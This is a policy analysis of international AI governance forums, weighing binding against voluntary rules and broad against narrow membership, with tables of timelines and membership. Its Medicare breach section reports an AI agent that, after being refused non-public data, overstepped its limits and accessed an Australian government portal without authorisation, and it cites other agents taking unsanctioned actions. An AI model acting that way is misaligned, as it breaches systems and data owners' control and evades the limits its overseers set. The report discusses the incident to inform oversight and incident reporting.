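The Global Dialogue is open to all 193 UN member states. Companies, scientists and campaign groups also take part. Its mandate is to share good practice, discuss the UN Panel's findings and make national rules more compatible. No other AI forum combines such wide membership with such a broad subject.

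It has very little authority, though. The General Assembly designed it for discussion, not for negotiating treaties. It meets for two days a year alongside another event and received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing offices. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first session in Geneva in July 2026, which the UN scheduled next to the ITU's AI for Good summit. The next is due in New York in May 2027.

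Before the first session, Camelli and de Mooij warned against "two days of scripted national statements". If all 193 governments spoke for five minutes each, they would take about 16 hours, or two full working days, before anyone could answer questions or hear from companies and charities. Written submissions and regional meetings can help, but staff must read and summarise what they produce.

The same forum would have difficulty delivering the Roadmap. Camelli and de Mooij want governments to negotiate the Roadmap's annexes across the first two sessions, yet they describe the Dialogue as non-negotiating. Governments could discuss a draft there, but they would have to agree on the text elsewhere, presumably in the General Assembly.

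Internet governance is a closer precedent for the Global Dialogue than for the network argument. The UN's long-running Internet Governance Forum covers many subjects, but Cihon and colleagues pointed out that it has no mandate to consolidate even principles, let alone negotiate agreements. The Global Dialogue could easily end up just as limited. It would be more useful if its co-chairs asked the other forums each year where their rules conflict and which problems none of them covers, and then published the answers. This would be close to the monitoring that Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2020, and governments would not have to negotiate anything.

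### Anchors, hooks and one requirement in three texts

Forums can also coordinate by linking their documents. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies, academics and civil society groups founded in 2016, proposed a way to do this in *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft it published with Microsoft. The draft arranges documents in a "stack", from broad declarations at the top through legislation to detailed technical standards at the bottom, and uses a "map" to sort them by subject, such as transparency or safety. An "anchor" is a document that provides the foundation for others, and a "hook" is one that builds on an anchor and connects it to another level of the stack or another subject on the map.

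The same document can be both an anchor and a hook. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) give the Hiroshima questionnaire as an example in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*. The questionnaire is an anchor for documents about identifying and managing risk, and a hook when somebody connects it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

The requirement that a developer should tell others what its model can and cannot do appears in three texts. For example, a company releasing a general-purpose model that drafts contracts well in English but makes frequent mistakes in Swahili should disclose both facts.

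| Text | Role | What the company should provide | Who receives it | If the company does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Anchor | Meaningful information about capabilities and limitations | People who use the system or whom it affects | No penalty |
| Hiroshima code, action 3 | Hook from the OECD principle to developers of advanced AI | A report on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | The public | No legal penalty |
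| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Hook from shared principles to binding law | Technical documentation, including test results | The AI Office on request; businesses that build on the model get a separate version | The Commission can fine it |

With a good map, the company can test the model in Swahili once and use the results for all three. But it cannot send the same document to everyone. A public statement that the model "performs less well in some languages" might be enough for the two voluntary texts, while the AI Office can ask how the company tested the model and what it found. The company also cannot use its file for the AI Office to inform the public, because that file is confidential.

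Participants at an April 2026 meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought the OECD principles and definition came closest to being a universal anchor. They warned of "anchor inflation", where calling too many documents foundational defeats the purpose. Some also feared that aligning rules would reduce them to the weakest version. One participant distinguished interoperability, which suits technical formats and shared terms, from compatibility between laws, which lets countries keep different policies. In the contract example, a common format for the Swahili test results would be interoperability. Countries can reasonably differ on whether a regulator may fine the company, because that is a political choice.

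A map also goes out of date quickly. The stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared what eight frameworks required or recommended about documenting models, including President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. Participants at the April meeting wanted a continuously updated map, and some suggested combining it with the OECD's database of policies from more than 80 countries.

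Only regulators can tell companies whether following one text is enough to comply with another. The Partnership on AI can show how ISO/IEC 42001 corresponds to the AI Act, but its comparison does not bind the European Commission, which has already rejected that standard. Before the New York session, governments could publish lists of the foreign test reports, audits and company disclosures they accept for each of their own rules. Such a list would give a small developer in Nairobi more practical help than another declaration of principles.

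## Do agreements have to be binding to work?

A government or company can drop a voluntary commitment the day after making it. People who want binding agreements expect this to happen as soon as keeping a promise would hurt their interests, for example by delaying a launch. Their opponents reply that governments accept legal duties only after negotiators have weakened them, and often fail to ratify even then. They argue that a voluntary text that companies follow achieves more than a treaty that never takes effect.

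The two sides often use "binding" in different senses. A treaty binds states, while a statute with penalties binds companies, and a country can have either without the other. The Framework Convention, for instance, will bind states but not companies, while EU law has largely adopted the OECD's non-binding definition of AI. Evidence that companies neglect voluntary pledges therefore supports national law, but is not enough to show that a treaty is needed.

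### How companies scored on the White House pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside testers attack its models. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

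The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.) OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to get credit for sharing information with government, because both had signed memoranda giving the American safety institute access to their models.

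These scores are weaker evidence of broken promises than they seem. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, and for seven of the eight commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. The watermarking scores are instead biased upward. They averaged 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges.

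The criticism of how the White House designed the scheme is more convincing. Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments, and much of the wording, such as "advancing privacy", was too vague to check. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments and suggest that companies report publicly after six months on what they have done about each one. A government could ask for both without passing a law.

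Voluntary codes between governments have disappointed in other fields. In 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from places that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* describes interviews held four years later with people who knew the subject in four high-income countries. Most reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code. A study 11 months after its adoption had found much the same.

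### Treaties that worked, and treaties that did not

Treaties have a much longer record, and in 2022 researchers published the first systematic review of it in the journal PNAS. Mathieu Poirier, who led the work, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, of which 82 were detailed enough to pool.

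Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefit. Studies linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less child labour, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

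Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four ways of getting states to comply. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed signs of working better. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed policy area and enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing the results.

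The Framework Convention relies on the methods that worked poorly. Its parties will report on themselves to a conference that cannot penalise them. The International Health Regulations, which are also binding, have had trouble with a similar arrangement. *Navigating Hurdles* reports that several countries did not meet clear obligations under them. Governments also assess their own readiness for epidemics each year, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question these reports because governments can manipulate them.

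The timing of the effects also poses a problem for treaty advocates. The team found the largest effects when countries signed, much smaller ones when they ratified and none when a treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duty does. The pattern may also arise because governments that intend to ratify often change their laws first, so some of the effect of a binding duty would appear before the duty exists.

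Trade treaties have an advantage that most others lack. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that each country opens its market in return for access to other markets, and can bring a claim if a partner cheats. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, because a government gains little when another treats its own citizens well. Disarmament treaties need independent inspection because every state has an interest in every other state's compliance.

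The PNAS review gives fairly direct reason to doubt the Framework Convention, which is a human rights treaty. A treaty on catastrophic risk would be more like a disarmament treaty, because one reckless developer could harm people everywhere. The security treaties in the review did no better on average, but few treaties of any kind have been studied rigorously, and a treaty with inspectors and sanctions would differ from most of them.

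Averages may also miss some of the ways treaties help. Uruguay relied on the WHO's tobacco convention to defend an anti-smoking measure before a tribunal, and *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the convention of "paramount importance" to that defence. If a developer challenges a government's AI law, the government could one day use the Framework Convention on AI in the same way.

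### Twenty governments and few duties on developers

Most governments have not made their own AI rules binding either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer by the paper's definition. It compiles the provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents from laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026.

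Of the 382 provisions identified, 85 (22%) were binding. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Australia had 45 provisions in total, more than any other country, but its binding ones covered only particular sectors.

Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them binding. Only two of the six require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. (The paper's abstract attributes such a requirement only to the EU.) Ninety of the 136 allow or require organisations to assess themselves.

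Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Elsewhere, the regulators that can penalise companies mostly predate general-purpose AI and supervise fields such as banking, online safety or data protection.

Yet a rule's legal form doesn't always predict its effect. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", partly because the government can exclude them from contracts. Guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates isn't law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In Chile, companies at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

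A voluntary rule can work when the body behind it can withhold something the company wants. Central banks, for example, issue licences, and ministries buy software. The OECD, the G7 and the network of AI safety institutes have nothing comparable to withhold from OpenAI or Google, although their member governments do.

The numbers have some limitations. Schwab and colleagues coded what the texts require and did not measure how often anyone complies. They chose the jurisdictions rather than sampling at random, and they based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which raises the EU's score. They also left out the United States, China and all military AI.

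### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the national health statistics agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructed the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

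| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

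On 24 July, during the first delay, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about OpenAI agents that had got into Hugging Face. It did not know that another OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier. When OpenAI did write, it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not notice the email until the next day.

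In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the case in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The department judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and found that the government's own procedures were not designed for such an incident.

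A binding deadline would have shortened only the middle delay. Brazil's judicial council requires reports within 72 hours when generative AI causes an adverse event in the courts. If OpenAI had faced the same limit, counted from 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still eight weeks after the breach. To shorten the first delay, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better as they worked. Only the Australian government could have shortened the last delay.

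### What each forum could have done

| Forum | Did it oblige OpenAI to tell Australia? | Did it offer a channel? | Could it have tested for the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | No | No | No, it writes standards for others to apply |
| OECD and GPAI | No | A common format for reports, but no inbox | No |
| Hiroshima Process | No, though its code asks companies to share information on incidents | Only an annual public report | No |
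| Framework Convention | No, it is not in force | No | No |
| The Network | No | No formal one | Yes, if OpenAI had given a member access |
| UN Panel | No | No | No, it assesses existing evidence |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | No | No |

OpenAI had made voluntary promises relevant to the case. It took part in the Hiroshima scheme and had agreed with the White House to share information about risks with governments. It had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study and was one of only two companies credited with sharing information with government. But it earned that credit through an agreement with the American institute, and that agreement did not help Australia.

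The Framework Convention would probably not have helped even if it had been in force. Australia has not signed it, it imposes duties on states, and its research exemption might have covered an internal agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have shown whether a company would warn the owner of a hacked website, either.

The network of AI safety institutes came closest to being useful. Australian testers had helped run its 2025 exercise on hacking, but in that exercise the testers told the agents to hack. To detect what happened in June, they would have needed to give an agent an ordinary research task, block its access to some of the data and see whether it stopped. The Network's guidance does not yet cover such tests.

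Testing can reveal such behaviour. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute of 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A government institute might therefore have seen the problem in OpenAI's agent too, but only with access to an internal system that OpenAI had no duty to share.

Even the strictest binding law might not have done better. Schwab and colleagues found no country outside the EU where a model's developer has a binding duty to report serious incidents. The EU's duty is backed by fines, but it might not have applied here because its threshold is serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the direct effects in Australia were minor. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. A report under the AI Act would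 also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, not to Australia.

So a binding law can still miss the case if its trigger is wrong or the report goes to the wrong government. The Australian government now plans its own law, which it intends to introduce in 2027. On 10 November it announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would do the checks. Australia would then have both the ability to test models and the power to act, a combination Schwab and colleagues found only in the EU.

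### What would settle the dispute

Advocates of binding rules can fairly say that OpenAI, the company with the best record on paper, knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling the affected agency, and faced no set penalty for waiting. The case shows that a good score can mean little for a country that was not party to the promise, though one case does not prove that voluntary commitments always fail.

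Opponents of binding rules can fairly answer that no AI law made OpenAI search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", find the breach and report it. A company that fears prosecution for what it finds may search less thoroughly. India's guidelines address this by promising that reports to a planned national database of AI incidents will carry no threat of penalty. Australia's review suggested making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, which could discourage them from looking for problems if they also had a duty to report them. It would be safer to punish late reporting heavily and treat prompt reports leniently.

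The sceptics have the better case on treaties so far. The evidence favours treaties with sanctions or a real exchange of benefits, and the Framework Convention has neither. A narrower agreement might do better, such as one in which each government requires its developers to notify, within a fixed number of days, any country whose systems their AI agents enter without permission. The United States and China would both gain from such warnings, although Australia, with no frontier developer, would have little to offer in return. Governments can agree on the format of the warnings before they have a treaty. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that they can build shared reporting standards now, while political agreement remains slow.

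Australia's planned law could be a good test of whether penalties matter. Researchers could measure how long companies take to report an incident to the government after discovering it, before and after the law takes effect. They could compare Australia with Canada, which has an institute to evaluate models but no duty to report incidents. If delays fell in Australia but not in Canada, that would be strong evidence for binding rules. If they fell equally in both countries before the law applied, bad publicity or voluntary standards would be the more likely cause.

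Delays might also fall in both countries only once Australia's law was in force. This would suggest that companies apply the strictest country's rule everywhere, in which case a few national laws could achieve much of what a treaty would. The comparison would require companies to disclose when they discovered each incident. Someone outside the companies would also have to look for incidents they had missed or kept quiet, because a company that stopped looking would have no late reports.

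## Does wide membership make a forum too slow?

A guide to testing today's AI agents may be of little use in two years, when companies are running quite different ones. Some experts prefer small groups of governments mainly for this reason. The G7 wrote its Hiroshima code in about five months, and even Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead on AI, accept that such groups are faster.

Supporters of universal forums answer that a government has little reason to enforce rules it had no part in writing. They also expect small groups to overlook problems their own members do not have. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money platforms and a local language. Engineers in rich countries who test fraud safeguards only with English emails and bank cards will not learn whether those safeguards work against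 such a scam.

### How long each forum took

The table shows the number of months from each forum's mandate to its first usable output. An output is usable if someone outside the forum, such as a company or a health ministry, can use it in their own decisions without waiting for another body to act. A code of conduct or a scientific report that an official can cite meets this definition, but a treaty does not until it enters into force.

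| Forum | Governments or national bodies involved | Start | First usable output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process | 7 and the EU | Launch, May 2023 | Code of conduct, October 2023 | 5 |
| OECD AI Principles | About 40 | Expert drafting, September 2018 | Principles, May 2019 | 8 |
| UN Panel | 193 | UN resolution, August 2025 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 10 |
| The Network | 9 and the EU | Seoul statement, May 2024 | Guidance for evaluators, July 2026 | 26 |
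| GPAI | 14 and the EU at launch | Announcement, December 2018 | Expert studies, after the June 2020 launch | More than 18 |
| SC 42 | 39 with a vote (2024) | Founding, 2017 | Six standards by December 2020 | 47 at most |
| Framework Convention | 57 and the EU | Feasibility study, 2019 | None, as it is not in force | At least 83 so far |
| Global Dialogue | 193 | UN resolution, August 2025 | None | 15 so far |
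| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | None | 16 so far |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Japan proposed AI principles to the G7 in April 2016, three years before the OECD adopted its own. The wait for the UN scientific panel's report is 21 months rather than ten if it is counted from September 2024, when governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the panel. SC 42 looks slower if only ISO/IEC 42001 counts, because it published that standard about six years after its founding.

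The answer also depends on what counts as "usable". The Network ran its first joint test within six months of the Seoul statement, but the results mainly interested the institutes themselves. The Global Dialogue has produced a co-chairs' summary, which records four areas of "emerging convergence", including the need for sustained investment in computing power and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A minister could quote this in a speech, but it would not help her choose a supplier or write a rule.

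### What 24 months means for an AI agent

The Council of Europe adopted the text of its AI treaty on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The EU ratified it almost exactly two years later (Council of Europe, 2026).

The UN Panel gives two rates of growth for the length of software tasks that agents can complete, a doubling every seven months and a doubling every four. The EU ratified the treaty 24 months after the Council of Europe adopted it, which is time for about 3.4 doublings at the slower rate and six at the faster. If the best agents could just manage a one-hour programming task at adoption, then by ratification they could manage tasks of about 11 hours at the slower rate or 64 hours at the faster.

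The same calculation gives a factor of about 3 to 6 for the UN Panel's ten months and about 13 to 90 for the Network's 26 months. These factors describe certain software tasks, so they do not measure how much more dangerous AI has become.

Delays also matter much less for some texts than for others. The right to contest a decision about housing benefit remains relevant even when agents can write longer programs. The Framework Convention has had the longest delay of any text in the table, but the delay probably harms it the least. Guidance on testing agents suffers most from delay, and the Network has not yet published any.

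### Is breadth to blame?

The UN Panel, which 193 governments set up, took less time to report after its mandate than the ten-member Network took to publish its guidance. This suggests that wide membership is not the main cause of delay.

Wide membership did slow the creation of the UN Panel. After the Global Digital Compact, governments took 11 months to agree on the founding resolution, and the General Assembly took almost six more to appoint the members. The report followed less than five months later, so creating the Panel took nearly four-fifths of the 21 months.

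The closest comparison is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Its interim version appeared six months after Britain commissioned it. The UN Panel had a slight advantage because its members could draw on earlier editions of the Safety Report, but they also had more subjects to cover. By these figures, working through the UN added about 15 months. Most of this was a one-off delay, although the General Assembly will have to appoint a new set of members when the present terms end in February 2029.

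The Panel could work quickly once it existed because, unlike the climate panel, it does not need governments to approve its text. A forum's speed seems to depend far more on how many governments have to agree on the wording than on how many belong to it. The founding resolution had to satisfy every member government, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the negotiators reached consensus partly by leaving the Panel's procedures vague.

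Wide membership does not explain the treaty's 24 months either. The negotiations were over by then, and the EU only had to complete its own procedures. The treaty needs five ratifications no matter how many states sign it, so each new signatory makes that number easier to reach. A treaty among only five governments would have to wait for the slowest parliament.

A narrow membership does not guarantee speed either. JTC 21, the European standards committee, has no American, Chinese or Indian members, yet its first standard for the AI Act gained legal effect 64 months after the committee was founded.

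None of this proves that a universal forum could write binding rules quickly. So far, the UN has used its wide membership to appoint experts and hold a debate, both of which are much easier than negotiating obligations. The best evidence on negotiation is still the history of tariff talks, which took far longer once more than a hundred governments took part. Small groups probably have an advantage when every member must accept every sentence of a text.

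### Who has a seat, and what it lets them do

Wide membership is worth some delay only if the additional members can influence the result. The role of poorer countries varies greatly across the nine forums.

| Forum | Low- and middle-income countries | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Brazil, China and India, among others | Vote on drafts and send engineers to write them |
| OECD AI Principles | Colombia, Mexico and Türkiye, among others | Agree on revisions |
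| GPAI | Brazil and India, among others | Take part on equal terms with OECD members |
| Hiroshima Process | None in the G7; some in the Friends Group | Join workshops and studies; companies in some, such as Kenya and Nigeria, cannot file reports |
| Framework Convention | Eight signatories | Join the Conference of the Parties after ratifying |
| The Network | Kenya | Write test tasks and review results |
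| UN Panel | 17 of the 40 experts, if China counts | Write the report, in a personal capacity |
| Global Dialogue | All | Speak and make submissions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and Ethiopia, among others | No AI rules to decide on yet |

The Framework Convention is less global than its list of signatories suggests. The Dutch Treaty Database lists eight middle-income signatories, all members of the Council of Europe: Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru helped negotiate the text, according to the Council of Europe, but have not signed it. No African government took part in the negotiations or has signed the convention.

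The UN Panel has eight members from African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. This is a much better balance than any of the smaller forums has. But the list gives each expert's country rather than their place of work, so it may overstate how many see every day how AI is used in poorer countries.

The Global Dialogue is the easiest forum for governments to take part in, because most already have diplomats in Geneva and New York, while few have engineers to spare for SC 42. In July 2026 it drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). If about 30 UN members stayed away, at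 least 88 of the 118 countries outside the main AI discussions sent someone.

Attendance is harder for people without diplomatic passports. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaign groups asked for help with visas for participants from the global South, and for online and regional consultations. There seem to be no published figures on what a delegation or charity spends to take part in any of the nine forums.

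Many governments also arrive with few specific positions to argue for. The UN Panel reported that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. An official from a country without one can read out a statement in Geneva, but will struggle to say which of two incident-reporting formats would suit that country's hospitals.

### What the 1,500 submissions showed

The Global Dialogue's six-month consultation drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

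The published results do not show a split between poor countries that want capacity and rich ones that want safety. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) points out that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Many of the people who put safety first therefore presumably live in the same countries as the officials who put capacity first.

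The difference may also be smaller than it looks because of how the form worked. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes as priorities for urgent action, but the question, reproduced in the OECD's own submission (OECD, 2026), did not ask them to rank their choices. If 90 out of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 88 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though most governments chose both. The ITU's announcement gave no percentages, so readers cannot tell whether the real gap was two points or 40.

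The ITU also described support for continuing the process as an area of consensus because more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for it. The rest may not have objected, but calling this a consensus overstates the support.

Governments' priorities seem to have influenced the result more. Much of the first two areas of convergence in the co-chairs' summary is about building capacity and closing gaps in infrastructure. The third area is human rights and the protection of children, and the fourth is international cooperation. Safety had its own plenary session but is not the main subject of any of the four. Perhaps the participants agreed less about it, or perhaps the UN mostly treats a subject as an area of convergence when governments agree on it.

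Advocates for poorer countries also want different things. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, called for funded commitments and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, questioned whether more access to AI is always desirable. They wanted more attention to who profits from spreading a "brittle and risky technology", and to governments that promote AI despite the social and environmental harm it does.

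### Which tasks can wait for everyone

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of forum. Small coalitions would work on shared problems within a universal forum, through what the UN calls a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Governments, researchers and AI companies might agree on a standard for detecting deepfakes, for example, and others could adopt it later. Chatham House accepts that badly run coalitions could add to the fragmentation they are supposed to reduce.

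In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a target of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House says this could include shared terminology, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in several languages. The target looks realistic for the paperwork, since much of the terminology already exists at the OECD and SC 42, and the OECD has a common format for incidents. It looks optimistic for multilingual testing, because the Network's AI graders were unreliable in several languages.

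A good way to divide the work between small groups and wider forums is by how hard a mistake would be to correct later. Small groups should write the tests for AI agents, because they can replace a poor test within months and other countries lose little by waiting for the better version. Warnings about newly discovered flaws are even more urgent, so small groups should issue those too, without waiting to consult 193 governments.

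Definitions, however, need wider input early, because once regulators and companies have built their databases around one definition of an AI incident, a country that joins later will find it very hard to change. A small group can still write the first draft, but should test it in countries outside the group before making it final. For example, a hospital in Dakar and a mobile money company in Nairobi could each fill in the proposed incident form for a real case, which would take weeks rather than years. Evidence on how AI affects different languages and economies also needs contributors from many countries, as do rules meant to bind everyone.

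Capacity-building needs both wide participation and small groups. Poorer countries should help decide what the money is for, but a few partners can deliver a project without waiting for the rest. Brazil's AI plan, for instance, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Aneja and Gupta would also give regional meetings a lasting mandate and their own resources, so that they could shape the Dialogue's agenda instead of just sending comments.

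The Dialogue may not last long enough to try this. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that its mandate covers only one more session, whereas the UN Panel's runs for three years. Several saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, though others found the discussion abstract. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next session on 3 and 4 May 2027, and governments will have to decide whether to continue the Dialogue after that.

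Better records would help them decide. ISO could publish when work on each standard began, how many comments each country made and how many of those changed the text. The UN could release the consultation results by country and type of respondent. The most important missing evidence is on consent, because nobody has shown that governments follow AI rules more closely when they helped write them. If the Network's members invite outside comments on their planned guidance on agents, researchers could check a year later whether the countries that commented use the guidance more than similar countries that did not.

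## Can the forums work while the United States and China disagree?

Some experts think a forum can do little about advanced AI unless the United States and China both take it seriously, since together they have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. In a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial that autumn unless the two governments first cooperated on specific problems. Their examples were how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models and how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system.

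Others think a coalition can set rules that American and Chinese companies will follow whatever their governments say. A developer that wants European customers has to comply with the AI Act whether its head office is in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

The two camps often have different tasks in mind. A coalition can set conditions for what companies sell to its members, but it can't make the United States or China keep humans in charge of weapons, or admit that an AI agent from one of its own laboratories has broken into foreign systems.

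### What the United States accepts and refuses

In November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He has warned that international governance could hold his country back in its race with China. Earlier, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointment of the UN Panel. At the Global Dialogue, its representative talked mostly about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

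But the United States has not left the forums. The Biden administration signed the Framework Convention in September 2024, and as of late October 2026 the United States had not withdrawn its signature. The Trump administration has not ratified the treaty and, given the president's views, probably won't. Even ratification might change little for American companies, because the treaty lets a government rely on voluntary measures for the private sector.

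The executive order of June 2026, which lets developers volunteer early access to their models, is a measure of this kind. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing. The only purpose it gives for the access is deciding whether a model counts as "covered". It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role.

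This could matter more to the Network than its change of name. The United States hosted the Network's first meeting but now leaves coordination to Britain. CAISI has its own testing agreements with the leading developers, and it isn't clear whether the new arrangement will connect to them. If it doesn't, the American officials who see a model first may not work with foreign testers.

The United States has put more diplomatic effort into Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025. Ten of its 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in June 2026. There, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

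Pax Silica's first practical project is a system for recording where chips and minerals come from, so that customs officers can clear them faster. The State Department plans a pilot with Panama's ports and expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. Several participants in the July discussion questioned what the initiative had to offer without a public framework or roadmap, and some thought the funding was small for its goals. Pax Silica has no rules on AI safety, but records of where chips go could help inspectors if governments agreed to a treaty limiting large training runs.

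### China's preference for bodies open to every state

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. China did not join the Network that grew out of the next summit, in Seoul, and is not part of GPAI or the Hiroshima Process. Guey and colleagues classify all three as "values-gated", meaning that they admit governments with similar political values.

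China has been more active in forums that any country can join. It votes in SC 42, supported the UN Panel and, according to Guey and colleagues, presents the UN as the main venue for global rules. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative on evaluating AI models at the ITU's summit in Geneva. The academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and resources, which is close to what the Network does without China.

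Self-interest as well as principle shapes which forums each country prefers. China has many potential allies in a body of 193 states, and such a body is unlikely to base membership on how states use AI on their own citizens. The United States likewise prefers forums in which most members are its allies. This helps explain why the two countries share only SC 42 and the Global Dialogue, neither of which tests its members' values or can impose rules on them.

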